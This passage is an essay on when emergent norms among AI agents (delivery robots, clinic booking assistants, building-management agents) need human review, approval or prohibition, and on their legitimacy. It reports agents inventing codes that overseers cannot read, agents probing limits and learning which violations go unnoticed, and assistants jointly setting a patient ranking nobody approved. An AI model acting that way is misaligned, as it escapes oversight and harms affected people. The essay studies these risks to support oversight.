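Putting a norm into words can also change it. "Wait for any robot on your left" might describe 99 per cent of crossings in the logs. In the other 1 per cent, four robots may have arrived together, and perhaps they have learned that one of them should edge forward. If the council approves the sentence, the robot that edges forward breaks the rule, even though it is doing what the others expect and preventing a jam.

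AgentCity's last check wouldn't catch this mistake, because it compares the finished contract with the proposal, item by item, but doesn't compare the proposal with what agents were already doing. The council could attach recorded crossings, including rare ones, to the written rule and treat them as part of what it had approved. Canon law has a similar principle: "Custom is the best interpreter of laws." When the wording of the left-hand rule doesn't settle a case, reviewers could look at how the robots have handled it.

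Some patterns are too obscure even for this. For example, nobody could have discovered the cause of the naming game's drift towards M by asking the agents. English judges refused to enforce a custom that was too uncertain, and designers can likewise decline to ratify a pattern that nobody can describe well enough to predict. They would still have to monitor the pattern, since declining to ratify it doesn't make it go away.

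### Approval without understanding

Ruan and Zhang warn that if too few members of the human panel make competent decisions in good faith, its review becomes a "rubber stamp". Most of their safeguards address dishonesty. Panel members can't judge cases that involve their own agents, no member can be the sole approver of the same type of decision more than twice in a row, and two-thirds of the panel can vote to take a member's deposit. These safeguards don't help an honest reviewer who doesn't understand the rule, and Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that their design cannot guarantee competence.

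English law had a similar safeguard against self-interest. The mayor and aldermen of London could certify that a city custom existed, but not if the city stood to gain from it, for example by collecting a toll. On that principle, a delivery firm shouldn't certify a pricing norm that raises its own fees, even if its approval counts in other cases.

Recent, indirect evidence suggests that people have trouble understanding agents' norms. Many observers assumed that the agents had created Moltbook's religion themselves before anyone had traced where it came from, and even the specialists who investigated OpenAI's message board could not be sure how far its agents had coordinated. Neither case provides an error rate for reviewers, because nobody had asked these people to approve or reject a norm. Summaries might make reviewing norms easier, but in Rehm's fishery the information shown on a ballot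 strongly affected how agents voted, and people may be influenced in the same way.

How much an approval is worth depends on how often the reviewer rejects harmful norms. Suppose 10 per cent of the norms that reach a reviewer are harmful, and a careless reviewer approves 98 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the harmful ones. Then 9.3 per cent of the approved norms are harmful, barely less than without any review. If the reviewer approved only 30 per cent of the harmful norms, the figure would fall to 3.3 per cent.

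A council could test how well its reviewers catch harmful norms by slipping known examples into the queue and counting how many they reject. It could then give reviewers more time, or require a trial in simulation before the vote, and see whether they reject more of them.

Approval can also make someone answerable. When a named official signs off the column of robots, pedestrians know whom to blame, even if the official never understood it. But that is a reason to name someone responsible for every norm, including those that nobody has approved. The signature itself isn't a reason to trust a norm, because an official who couldn't have recognised the harm provides very little protection against it.

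### Norms that should keep changing

A norm can be useful because agents keep adjusting it, and approval may stop them from doing so. Suppose the council ratifies the left-hand rule in spring, and in summer the cafés put out tables that hide robots coming from the left. The robots might have learned to wait for those coming from the right at these corners instead. If the council penalises them for departing from the rule, they may keep colliding until the council meets again.

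Under canon law, a later law or a contrary custom revokes a custom that goes against or beyond the law. But a new law revokes a custom that is immemorial or a hundred years old only if it mentions that custom expressly, and a universal law doesn't ordinarily revoke local customs. A contrary custom would itself need the legislator's specific approval or thirty years of observance, and thirty years is far too long for robots that can change their habits in a week.

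An expiry date is quicker. If approval of the left-hand rule lapses every six months, someone has to check twice a year whether the rule still works. A missed deadline needn't cause a jam, because approval never made the robots wait for the left, and they will keep waiting after it lapses. But if approvals come up for renewal faster than people can review them, renewal will become routine and approval will be a rubber stamp again. Morris-Martin and colleagues instead suggest reconsidering a norm when many agents violate it. This suits the café corners well, provided the robots remain free enough to violate the rule.

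Another solution is to approve limits and let the norm change within them. The council could approve any crossing rule that keeps wheelchair ramps clear, keeps the average wait below ten seconds and causes no more collisions than the present one. Robots could then switch sides near the cafés without asking the council. This is a form of approval by class, and it depends on the council choosing the right limits. It also needs a condition on how robots switch rules, since the left-hand and right-hand rules might each meet the limits while a mixture of the two blocks every crossing. The council could let robots adapt freely at a single corner but require the firms to give notice before changing the rule across the town.

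## Who would have to accept an agent norm for it to be legitimate?

Unlike an elected town council that approves a street-crossing rule, a firm that approves an agent norm can't claim to speak for the people the norm affects. Some of these norms may determine who gets things that people badly need.

In another invented case, a skin clinic has 20 appointments a week and 50 patients who want one. Every patient uses an AI assistant from one of four firms. At first, each assistant reserved several appointments as a precaution and cancelled late, so five a week went unused and luck decided who got the other 15. After some months of messaging one another, the assistants settled on a ranking that no human wrote. Patients with urgent symptoms go first. Those who can come at any hour go next, because their requests are easiest to place, and those with fixed hours go last. If an assistant books out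 of turn, the others stop swapping appointments with it.

| Patients | Number | Chance of being seen that week, before | Chance of being seen that week, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgent** | 10 | 30% | 100% |
| **Routine, free at any hour** | 20 | 30% | 50% |
| **Routine, fixed hours** | 20 | 30% | 0% |
| **Total seen** | | 15 patients | 20 patients |

The clinic now sees five more patients a week, including all the urgent ones, but a bus driver who works fixed shifts and has a harmless-looking mole may never reach the front of the queue.

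Most of the patients have never heard of the ranking, so it means little that they put up with it. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that those in power have a right to rule. Philosophers usually mean the right itself, and many distinguish it from justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls thought legitimacy demands less than justice, so a ranking could be legitimate without being the fairest one available.

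### Did the patients agree?

According to consent theories, nobody has authority over adults who haven't agreed to it. John Locke, who made this idea central to political thought in the seventeenth century, accepted that people can agree tacitly. For example, when the chair of a board proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections, members who say nothing have agreed. A. John Simmons, whose conditions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, thinks silence counts as consent only if everyone understands that it does and knows how and when to consent. Consenting must also be easy, and refusing must not have overly harmful consequences.

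The patients accepted terms of service, which perhaps said that an assistant "may coordinate with other assistants". But they couldn't agree to a ranking they didn't know about. A patient who stopped using their assistant would also gain little, because the other 49 assistants would still follow the ranking. David Hume made a similar objection to Locke. He argued that people don't consent to a government by staying in the country where they were born, just as someone carried onto a ship doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when the only way off is to jump into the sea.

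Defenders of consent reply that an agreement can be binding even when the alternative was bad. People buy health insurance because they fear going without care, and they still owe the premiums. But insurance buyers, unlike the patients, know what they are buying.

Requiring consent also lets people refuse for bad reasons. A patient who objects to letting sicker people go first could escape the ranking's authority by saying no. Simmons accepts that an institution can be worth having and still lack authority over a particular person. On that view, the clinic may be better off with the ranking, but the patients have no duty to obey it.

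### Does the rule help them do what they ought to do?

Under Joseph Raz's service conception, authority depends on whether it serves the people under it. They must be likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by treating its directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

The reasons involved go beyond self-interest. Someone with a harmless mole has a reason to let a person with a suspected melanoma go first, but can't see anyone else's medical notes. If everyone's assistant follows the ranking, the sicker person goes first, which no patient could have arranged alone. A legitimate directive also replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, so the patient doesn't have to reconsider the ranking every week.

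Authority of this kind binds people only on matters where following it helps them, so the patients might have a duty to accept one part of the ranking and not another. Putting urgent cases first probably meets that condition for everyone, but putting patients with fixed hours last does not help the bus driver act on any obvious reason, unless the clinic can't fill its appointments another way.

Suppose it can, and the assistants give the remaining appointments to whoever has waited longest. All 20 appointments are still filled, and routine patients have an average 25 per cent chance of getting one. That is slightly worse for them than the old scramble, but sick people go first and everyone else gets a turn. This version probably passes Raz's test for nearly every patient, although nobody has consulted them.

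Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose better friends for people than they would choose themselves, but would still have no right to do so. Whether to have a mole removed is probably also a decision people should make for themselves, unlike the order of a waiting list.

Stephen Darwall objects that good guidance is not enough for authority. A client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser can't demand obedience. Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow a directive without owing that duty to whoever issued it. In a harsher case from Thomas Christiano, an opponent of the Nazis agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because anyone else would run it better. Following their orders may be his best way to slow production, yet it seems perverse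 to say that the Nazis have authority over him.

Nathan Adams would therefore also require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise its responsibility for changing what other people ought to do. The clinic's ranking has trouble meeting this condition because nobody issued it or has taken responsibility for it. Raz was writing about people and bodies that give directives, so applying his service conception to an emergent norm is a stretch, but it can still show whether patients have good reason to let their assistants follow the ranking.

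### Could every patient accept it?

The patients differ in their religion, politics and health, and may never agree on why one should be seen before another. Theories of public justification look for rules that such people could all accept. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. He meant this standard for constitutional essentials and basic justice, and the order of a waiting list is a smaller matter. But on one reading of Rawls, citizens need only accept the procedure behind a decision, and the ranking didn't come from any public procedure.

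Gerald Gaus's version is easier to apply to a single rule. Reasonable people only have to converge on the rule, and their reasons can differ. Patients might all want urgent cases to go first, one out of compassion, another on religious grounds, and a third for fear of becoming an urgent case later. Gaus also thought that several rules might be acceptable, and that a society could settle on one as people gradually adjusted to one another. His theory therefore accommodates emergent norms more readily than most.

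The ranking still fails, because it cuts the bus driver's chance of an appointment from 30 per cent to zero. Such a patient could reasonably prefer the old scramble. The longest-wait version does better. It lowers the driver's average chance to 25 per cent when the problem is routine, but guarantees an appointment if the mole starts to look dangerous.

The result depends on who counts as reasonable. If nearly everyone does, hardly any rule will pass, and if few people do, the theorist has in effect chosen which rules pass. Simmons objects that what people would accept under ideal conditions might show that an institution is good, but can't give it authority over them. The test is also easy to abuse because the agreement can be hypothetical. A firm could announce, without speaking to any patients, that every reasonable patient would accept its ranking.

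### Did they have a say?

Democratic accounts of legitimacy require real participation. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that laws are legitimate only if citizens take an active part in justifying them, and that tacit consent is not enough. Some modern theorists hold that a fair procedure makes its results legitimate, since people will always disagree about which results are good. David Estlund points out that tossing a coin is also a fair procedure. One answer, which draws on Christiano's work, is that voting treats people publicly as equals in a way that a coin toss can't.

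The clinic's patients had no say in either version of the ranking. A firm might reply that its assistants have learned what patients want from thousands of conversations, and so represent them better than a vote would. Cristina Lafont rejects a similar argument about democracy, that citizens are valuable because they supply information that helps a government find the correct answer. She thinks citizens are owed a justification for the decision and have equal authority over it. The bus driver gave the assistant a list of free hours but no opinion on whether free hours should affect anyone's place in the queue.

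Other philosophers value democracy only for its results. For them, the lack of a vote would matter only if patients would have chosen a better ranking.

### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Fixed hours last | Longest wait first |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Fails | Fails |
| **Raz's service conception** | Passes in part | Probably passes for nearly everyone |
| **Public justification** | Fails | Probably passes |
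| **Democratic say** | Fails | Fails |

The accounts differ most clearly on the longest-wait rule. It is efficient and considerate, and Raz could accept it without a vote, but the patients have not agreed to it or helped make it. A bad rule could also pass the democratic test. If the 30 patients who are urgent or free at any hour outvoted the other 20, they could put patients with fixed hours last in a fair vote.

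Peter defends a hybrid view, on which the legitimacy of political decisions doesn't depend only on respecting what citizens want. It suggests treating the two parts of the ranking differently. Doctors have good evidence that a suspected melanoma should be seen quickly, and patients don't need to vote on that. But medical evidence can't show whether free hours or a long wait should count for more, so the case for giving patients a say is much stronger on that question.

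Some of the assistants' habits don't need any human's acceptance. For example, they may have settled on a format for offering one another swaps, which binds no patient and changes nobody's place in the queue. The assistants' own acceptance might matter if they were owed respect, but that is a separate issue. A habit that looks purely technical can still affect people. If the format gave the best appointments to whichever assistant wrote first, patients with slower assistants would lose out.

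### Can the firms approve it on the patients' behalf?

Suppose the four firms examine the ranking and sign a statement approving it. They can't give that approval on behalf of the people in the queue. Each firm can decide what its own assistants do and make agreements with its own customers, but the patients hired the firms to book appointments, not to decide who should be seen first. Anyone who phones the clinic instead has no contract with any of the firms. The firms also have an interest in the ranking, because patients with fixed hours take more work to schedule.

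The firms might email every patient and treat silence as agreement. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings into a boardroom and proposes a date for the next meeting. Members who ignore the proposal haven't consented to it, because the window washer had no standing to make it. Defenders of tacit consent reply that anybody may make a proposal where no authority exists yet. That reply wouldn't help the firms, because the clinic already has people in charge of its appointments.

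The firms could fairly reply that nobody can hold a vote on everything. Supermarkets decide how their customers queue, and restaurants decide how long to hold a table. People accept this because the law limits what a business can do, customers can complain or go elsewhere, and little is at stake. Similarly, the firms could reasonably decide how long an assistant may hold an offered appointment before releasing it, provided they answer to a regulator if the limit shuts some patients out.

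The reply is much weaker when applied to the ranking itself. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, imagine many communities that each adapt AI systems to their own norms, so that people can "vote with their feet". They acknowledge that moving between communities may be too burdensome. The clinic's patients can change firms easily, but every firm's assistants follow the same ranking, so changing makes no difference. A delayed diagnosis is also a serious harm. The clinic, or the public body that oversees it, should therefore decide the order of the queue. If the clinic consulted patients and then adopted the assistants' ranking, the ranking's authority would come from the clinic's public role rather than from the firms' signatures.

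### The dispute of November 2026

That month, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about a much larger transfer of decisions to machines. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

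Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original report.

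Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to the clinic. Each assistant only completes the task of booking an appointment for its user, but together the assistants govern a queue. Nobody proposed giving them that power, so nobody had a chance to object. The firms' staff, the clinic's managers and the patients are all human and may want different rankings, so slogans about human control don't settle the matter either.

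### Institutions that agents could consult

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, has worked with colleagues on institutions that could let the public settle such questions as fast as agents act. Their theory of social order doesn't assume that a society's members are human. Members need a shared way of classifying behaviour as acceptable or not, and enough of them must be willing to penalise what the group rejects, for example by refusing to trade with the offender. Small groups can classify behaviour by talking it over, but larger ones need a recognised body, such as a court, to settle doubtful cases.

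In Hadfield's model, people will back a recognised body's decisions only if it has certain features, including clarity, stability, generality and neutrality, which philosophers have long associated with the rule of law. Such a body also makes rules easier to change, as with seat belt laws.

Hadfield and her colleagues think AI agents will need "normative competence", the ability to notice disapproval, work out what caused it and adjust. Fixed instructions won't be enough, because no firm can foresee every case and the law has gaps. But an agent that is good at avoiding penalties might learn which violations go unnoticed, so it must also comply when nobody would catch it. Agents would also have to help with enforcement, because if people dealt mostly with AI agents that overlooked wrongdoing, they would have less reason to obey the law.

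To guide the agents, Hadfield and her colleagues propose "Model Specification Institutions". Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards and produce examples for training. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who took part. An agent unsure what to do could send its question to an online service. The service might refer the question to a human jury or, when time was short, predict what a jury would decide. Real juries would regularly hear cases to keep the predictions accurate.

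A jury of patients could decide that ties at the clinic go to whoever has waited longest. If a night-shift nurse can come only at eight in the morning and someone else has waited a day longer, the nurse's assistant could ask the service who should have the eight o'clock appointment. Other assistants would refuse to swap with any that ignored the answer. The patients would then have a say in the rule without voting on each booking.

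This is still a research agenda, and the legitimacy of such an institution would depend on who ran it. Hadfield and her colleagues suggest that a retailers' trade association could set one up for its members, which seems reasonable for a rule about choosing suppliers. If the four firms set one up to rank patients, the ranking would again have only private approval. Predicted verdicts would also be open to Lafont's objection if real patients rarely sat on the juries, because predicting what people would say gives them no authority.

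### When people learn norms from machines

Patients can check the assistants' ranking only if their opinions don't come from it. The theory of Leibo and colleagues explains how a norm among agents might influence the people it affects. It treats people as somewhat like language models, which choose an action by continuing a familiar pattern. In this theory, precedent sustains a convention, which becomes a norm once it is also conventional to approve or disapprove of the behaviour.

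No human has to be involved in this process. Leibo and colleagues consider how norms might evolve independently in machine-only social systems, and conclude that people could also learn the norms of their own communities from AI, though this would not always be desirable. At the clinic, the assistants would use last month's bookings as precedents and refusals to swap as sanctions. An assistant might then tell the bus driver that people with fixed hours usually give way. If enough patients heard and repeated this, they might come to think that a driver who complained was being selfish.

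This story is conjecture, though Liapis and Panagopoulos's work on phrases that spread from language models to people suggests that something milder already happens. If the story came true, a survey would show that patients accepted the ranking. Leibo and colleagues define the legitimacy of a powerful actor's conduct as its appropriateness in the eyes of the less powerful, which is close to Weber's sense of the word. By that definition, the ranking could become legitimate because it had led patients to approve of it.

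Consent and voting have the same problem, because the norm may have shaped the attitudes people express through them. Raz's test is less vulnerable, because a bus driver who stops complaining still has the same reasons to want a diagnosis. Leibo and colleagues recommend that developers disclose the norms they deliberately build into AI systems, but that wouldn't cover this norm, which no developer built. The clinic would get a more reliable answer if it asked patients how to order the queue before the assistants had spent years ordering it. If it was too late for that, it could ask patients at another clinic where the assistants had settled on a different ranking.

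## Which norms should be left alone, reviewed or forbidden?

The clinic's assistants have at least two norms, a format for offering swaps and a ranking of patients. A designer could leave the format alone, send the ranking to someone who can approve or reject it, and forbid any norm that lets patients buy a place in the queue. Leaving a norm alone is a mild form of deference. People ratify a norm by reviewing and approving it, and they override one before it forms by forbidding it. The designer still needs a way to decide how to treat each norm.

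### The costs of deciding

One criterion comes from the study of voting rules. *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) distinguishes two costs that a person can expect from a shared activity. External costs come from other people's actions, which the person can't control. Decision-making costs are the time and effort the person spends reaching agreement.

As more people have to agree before a group can act, external costs fall and decision-making costs rise. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a town where any resident could order a street repair at all the taxpayers' expense. Residents would order far too many repairs. If everybody had to agree, nobody could impose a cost on anyone else, but each person could hold out for a larger share of the gains. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* recommends the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

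Suppose five delivery firms are choosing how many of them must agree before the town's crossing rule changes, and a typical firm expects these costs:

| Firms that must agree | External cost | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| **2** | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| **3** | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| **4** | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| **5** | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Requiring four firms is cheapest. Adding the fifth would save 4 in external costs but add 20 to the cost of deciding.

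Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special in a bare majority, and concluded that a sensible group would use different rules for different kinds of decision. People would want near-unanimity before a group could take away their property or rights. If only the time and effort of reaching a decision mattered, they explain in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule. A designer who overrides norms at will can also decide with little effort, but outsiders risk losing property or rights as a result.

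The criterion assumes that people choose rules before they know which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that it has little relevance where one group expects always to have the advantage. A delivery firm knows it will never be a pedestrian, so it shouldn't be the one to estimate the burden its robots' norms place on pedestrians.

### A building with two tiers of rules

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, adapts the criterion for AI agents that help to run buildings. Ghoroghi's scheme has ordinary rules, which the parties can change fairly easily, and entrenched rules, which are harder to change. (Ruan and Zhang give AgentCity a similar upper tier, which agents cannot change at all.)

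In Ghoroghi's main example, an office building keeps its rooms between 21 and 26 degrees in summer. The tenants' agent may relax the upper limit by up to one degree when somebody pays for the inconvenience, and it only has to log its consent. An entrenched rule forbids temperatures above 28 degrees in occupied rooms. It protects people who have no part in the bargaining, some of whom may be unusually vulnerable to heat. Changing this rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human's approval.

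On a hot afternoon, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts for two hours. The building's agent proposes letting the rooms warm up, and the tenants' agent agrees to the extra degree. Before any command reaches the cooling plant, software predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, give or take 1.2. The plan fails on both tiers, because 27.5 is above the relaxed limit of 27 and the true peak could be as high as 28.7. The building's agent then offers a smaller cut and proposes cooling the rooms beforehand. The new prediction is 26.7 degrees, or 27.9 at the top of the margin, and the software accepts the plan 47 seconds after the grid's first request.

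The software allows for errors in its predictions only when it checks the 28-degree limit. Ghoroghi restricts the allowance to this check because the parties to an ordinary rule can bargain over the risk of a wrong prediction, while absent people can't. The event is a hypothetical worked example, and Ghoroghi notes that real prediction errors are often larger.

Ghoroghi is writing about rules that people set, but agents could develop norms within those rules. If the agents made a habit of relaxing the band every hot afternoon, the one-degree allowance would let that norm form without anyone's approval but would limit the relaxation to one degree.

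Buchanan and Tullock compared expected losses, meaning the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Ghoroghi doubts that anyone can defend a single set of probabilities for energy prices or the climate decades ahead, and so compares worst cases. Under this approach, a rule belongs in the entrenched tier if the worst harm to others from letting the parties present change it is greater than the worst harm from the rigidity and delay that entrenchment brings.

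### Three norms

The expected-cost version is easier to try first. Suppose a review costs 5 and catches all harm, a harmful norm costs outsiders 100, and a harmless norm is worth 20. The expected cost of leaving a norm alone is then 100 times the chance that it is harmful, and the expected cost of forbidding it is 20 times the chance that it is harmless.

| Norm | Chance of harm | Cost of leaving it alone | Cost of review | Cost of forbidding it |
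|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A message format** | 1% | **1** | 5 | 19.8 |
| **A rule for sharing a pavement** | 20% | 20 | **5** | 16 |
| **A price-matching rule** | 90% | 90 | 5 | **2** |

The designer should leave the message format alone, because a review would cost five times the harm it could be expected to prevent. The pavement rule is worth reviewing because it may well be useful but could also hold up pedestrians.

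Price-matching, in which sellers' agents copy one another's prices, is likely to keep prices high, as the pricing algorithms did. A review would also stop the harm, but it would nearly always end in rejection, so forbidding the norm in advance saves the cost of reviewing it. Forbidding it is the better choice only if its benefits are small. If a harmless version were worth more than 50, a one-in-ten chance of finding it would justify a review, which costs 5.

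A designer will rarely know the chance of harm this precisely, but a rough estimate will often do. With these costs, reviewing a norm is better than leaving it alone whenever the chance of harm is above 5 per cent. Cooter's test, whether those who shaped a norm also bear its effects, could help a designer judge if the chance is above or below 5 per cent without a full study of the norm's effects.

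### When the worst case is 10,000

Suppose hospital agents start using the message format to pass on drug doses, so that a misreading could cost outsiders 10,000 instead of 100. If the chance of a misreading is still 1 per cent, leaving the format alone has an expected cost of 100, so the designer should review it. A review would be worthwhile even if the chance were only slightly above 1 in 2,000.

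The assumption that reviews catch everything matters more here. If reviewers missed a fifth of the harm, allowing the format with review would have an expected loss of 25, with 20 from the missed harm and 5 from the review itself. Forbidding the format and making hospital agents write in plain English would have a lower expected loss of 19.8.

Worst-case reasoning also needs limits. If designers ignored probability, they would have to review even the original format, because its worst outcome of 100 is greater than 5. Nearly every norm would go to review, and there would be no point in sorting them. Ghoroghi's version avoids this if the designer considers only probabilities consistent with the evidence. Suppose engineers know only that the chance of a 10,000 loss is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between 0.1 and 100, and a cautious designer plans for 100. If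 tests later showed that the chance was at most 1 in 10,000, the highest expected loss would fall to 1, and the designer could leave the format alone again.

### Harm that nobody expected

When a norm first forms, the designer can only guess how likely it is to cause harm, and may not have thought of the kind of harm it will do. A designer who leaves a norm alone therefore has to keep monitoring it. Suppose a complaint is ten times as likely if the original message format is harmful as if it is harmless. A single complaint would then raise the chance of harm from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is enough to justify a review.

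An automatic monitor such as Alqithami's catches only harms that somebody has already listed, so designers need complaints from outsiders to learn about the rest. A monitor that looks for abrupt changes would probably also miss harm that builds up slowly. Darius and colleagues give the example of the gradual polarisation that social media can cause, which they contrast with a sudden blackout. An expiry date on a norm would make someone check for slow harm anyway.

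Monitoring is not enough when harm is irreversible, so norms that could cause such harm should be reviewed before agents rely on them. A hospital can't undo a fatal dose after someone complains. Ghoroghi similarly argues that a building's operator can be compensated later for a wrongly refused plan, while an overheated occupant suffers at once.

Prohibitions are harder to monitor than permissions, so a designer may never discover that a forbidden norm would have been useful. Ghoroghi points out that an approved plan produces measurements that can show it was a mistake, while a refused plan produces none. Ghoroghi suggests replaying refused plans in a more accurate model, using the weather and occupancy that actually followed. Designers could also test forbidden norms in simulation.

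### Norms that combine or drift

Suppose one group of robots has learned to wait against the shopfronts, and another to park along the kerb. Each group takes 60 centimetres of a pavement two metres wide. Either norm alone leaves 1.4 metres, but together they leave 80 centimetres, which is too narrow for a wheelchair user who needs 90. A reviewer who considered the norms separately might reasonably approve both.

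*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formally proves that this can happen with capabilities. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result alone can reach it together if it requires a capability from each. The smallest example needs only two harmless capabilities and the forbidden one they jointly make possible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a related proof for agents that exchange messages, constructing two that are safe on every input when they run alone but not when they run together.

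These proofs show that combinations can be dangerous, but not how often they are. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6 per cent included a step with more than one prerequisite. Most such steps may be harmless, as in Spera's example of an agent that needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight.

Designers can leave many low-risk norms alone if the norms don't affect one another. If 100 independent message formats each have an expected cost of 1, leaving them all alone costs 100 and reviewing them all costs 500. Sorting norms one at a time fails when one norm changes the harm that another can do, so reviewers should consider together any norms that use the same space, money or equipment. Ghoroghi notes that each approved command in a building uses up some of the spare cooling or electrical capacity, so agents may race to claim it.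 A designer needs a rule for sharing that capacity as well as a limit on each request.

Norms can also become harmful when their surroundings change. The benefits and harms of the robots' column on the pavement were equal at forty pedestrians, so a council that allowed it on a quiet street could require a new review once the count approached forty. The arrival of new kinds of agent should also trigger a review, and reviewers shouldn't wait long, since the five simulated towns that Akkil and colleagues compared had clearly diverged within the first week.

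The EU's AI Act uses a trigger of this kind for high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, which predates an amendment by the Digital Omnibus, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A system that keeps learning doesn't need one for changes that its provider determined in advance and that, according to the Commission's *Recital 128*, were also assessed at the outset. This resembles the tenants' agent's one-degree allowance, since people approve a range of change once and look again only when an agent goes outside it. But as Ghoroghi points out, systems are assessed one at a time under the Act, which doesn't expressly cover harm from several systems that each comply.

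### Messages that overseers can't read

The message format's low chance of harm depends on people being able to read the messages. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can develop unreadable codes just to save space. The study paired agents to treat a fictional alien. One agent could see the symptoms, and the other had the treatment manual. Each character they sent used up a second of the available time.

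With a time limit of 2,000 seconds, pairs running the strongest models kept to English and succeeded in 92.1 per cent of rounds. When the limit was 150 seconds and they could discuss their methods between rounds, they often invented codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant that the other agent should sound a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. These pairs still failed in most rounds, but they did better than pairs that had the same limit and no discussions.

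Nobody had given the agents a reason to hide anything. The researchers judge that most people would struggle to read the codes without a lot of time and context. New agents could partly learn the codes by watching. Even Llama 3.3, which invented no code, learned to use some of the codes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had developed. Designers therefore can't assume that agents that write plain English in testing will keep doing so among other agents.

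An unreadable format also makes other norms harder to review. If it caused reviewers to miss half the harm from the pavement rule, that rule's expected cost after review would rise from 5 to 15. The extra 10 is already twice the cost of reviewing the format, and agents might also use the format to coordinate prices.

Designers could require agents to record the discussions in which they define their codes, and could regularly test whether an independent model can translate a sample of messages. A failed translation would trigger a review. Where messages might carry prices or medical instructions, a ban on unreadable formats is easier to justify. Designers can also reduce the pressure that leads agents to develop codes, since agents with room to write English mostly did so.

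People may exploit the categories too. A firm could try to avoid the ban on price-matching by describing its price signals as a message format. Ghoroghi expects agents to probe any limit they know about and stay just inside it. He proposes capping how often an agent can revise a refused plan and penalising agents whose results are persistently worse than predicted. Reviewers of norms could occasionally check whether those in the lowest-risk category belong there.

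### Rights that costs can't buy

Suppose the robots learn to cut in front of wheelchair users at ramps because wheelchairs take longer to pass. Three wheelchair users each lose ten minutes a day, and 4,000 customers each get a parcel one second sooner. The customers gain about 67 minutes in total and the wheelchair users lose 30, so judging the norm by total time would favour keeping it. Many people would still say the robots should not be allowed to treat wheelchair users this way.

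The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rights describes Robert Nozick's view that rights are "side constraints", which limit how anyone may pursue good results. On this view, the designer must rule out norms that violate rights before comparing the costs of the rest. Buchanan and Tullock's demand for near-unanimity gives rights weaker protection. It makes them hard to take away because people fear large losses, but a large enough saving in decision-making costs could outweigh that fear.

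A designer who accepts Nozick's view needs some fixed prohibitions that agents can't bargain away, however much everyone else would gain. One such prohibition might rule out any norm that gives people lower priority because they are disabled. Agents also can't bargain away Ghoroghi's 28-degree limit from day to day, although the parties can change it through the more demanding procedure. He calls the number "a political choice, not a physical constant", so the people it protects should have a say in setting it.

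Fixed prohibitions can cause trouble in emergencies. Suppose a robot has to block a wheelchair ramp for a minute to deliver a defibrillator. Some philosophers would write an exception into the wheelchair user's right of access, so that the robot violates no right. Others object that nobody could list every exception in advance. Judith Jarvis Thomson preferred the view that one right can permissibly override another and still leave something owed, such as an apology or compensation. Even Thomas Nagel, who defends a view like Nozick's, accepts that some evils are great enough to justify terrible acts to prevent them.

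Designers should therefore keep fixed prohibitions few and specific, name someone who can suspend one in an emergency, and compensate anyone who loses by the suspension. They also need to decide which prohibition takes priority when agents can't obey them all. Ghoroghi describes a building where a heatwave, a limit on the power supply and a broken chiller leave no permissible command, but doesn't settle which prohibition should give way. If people don't decide the order beforehand, the agents may develop a norm for that too.
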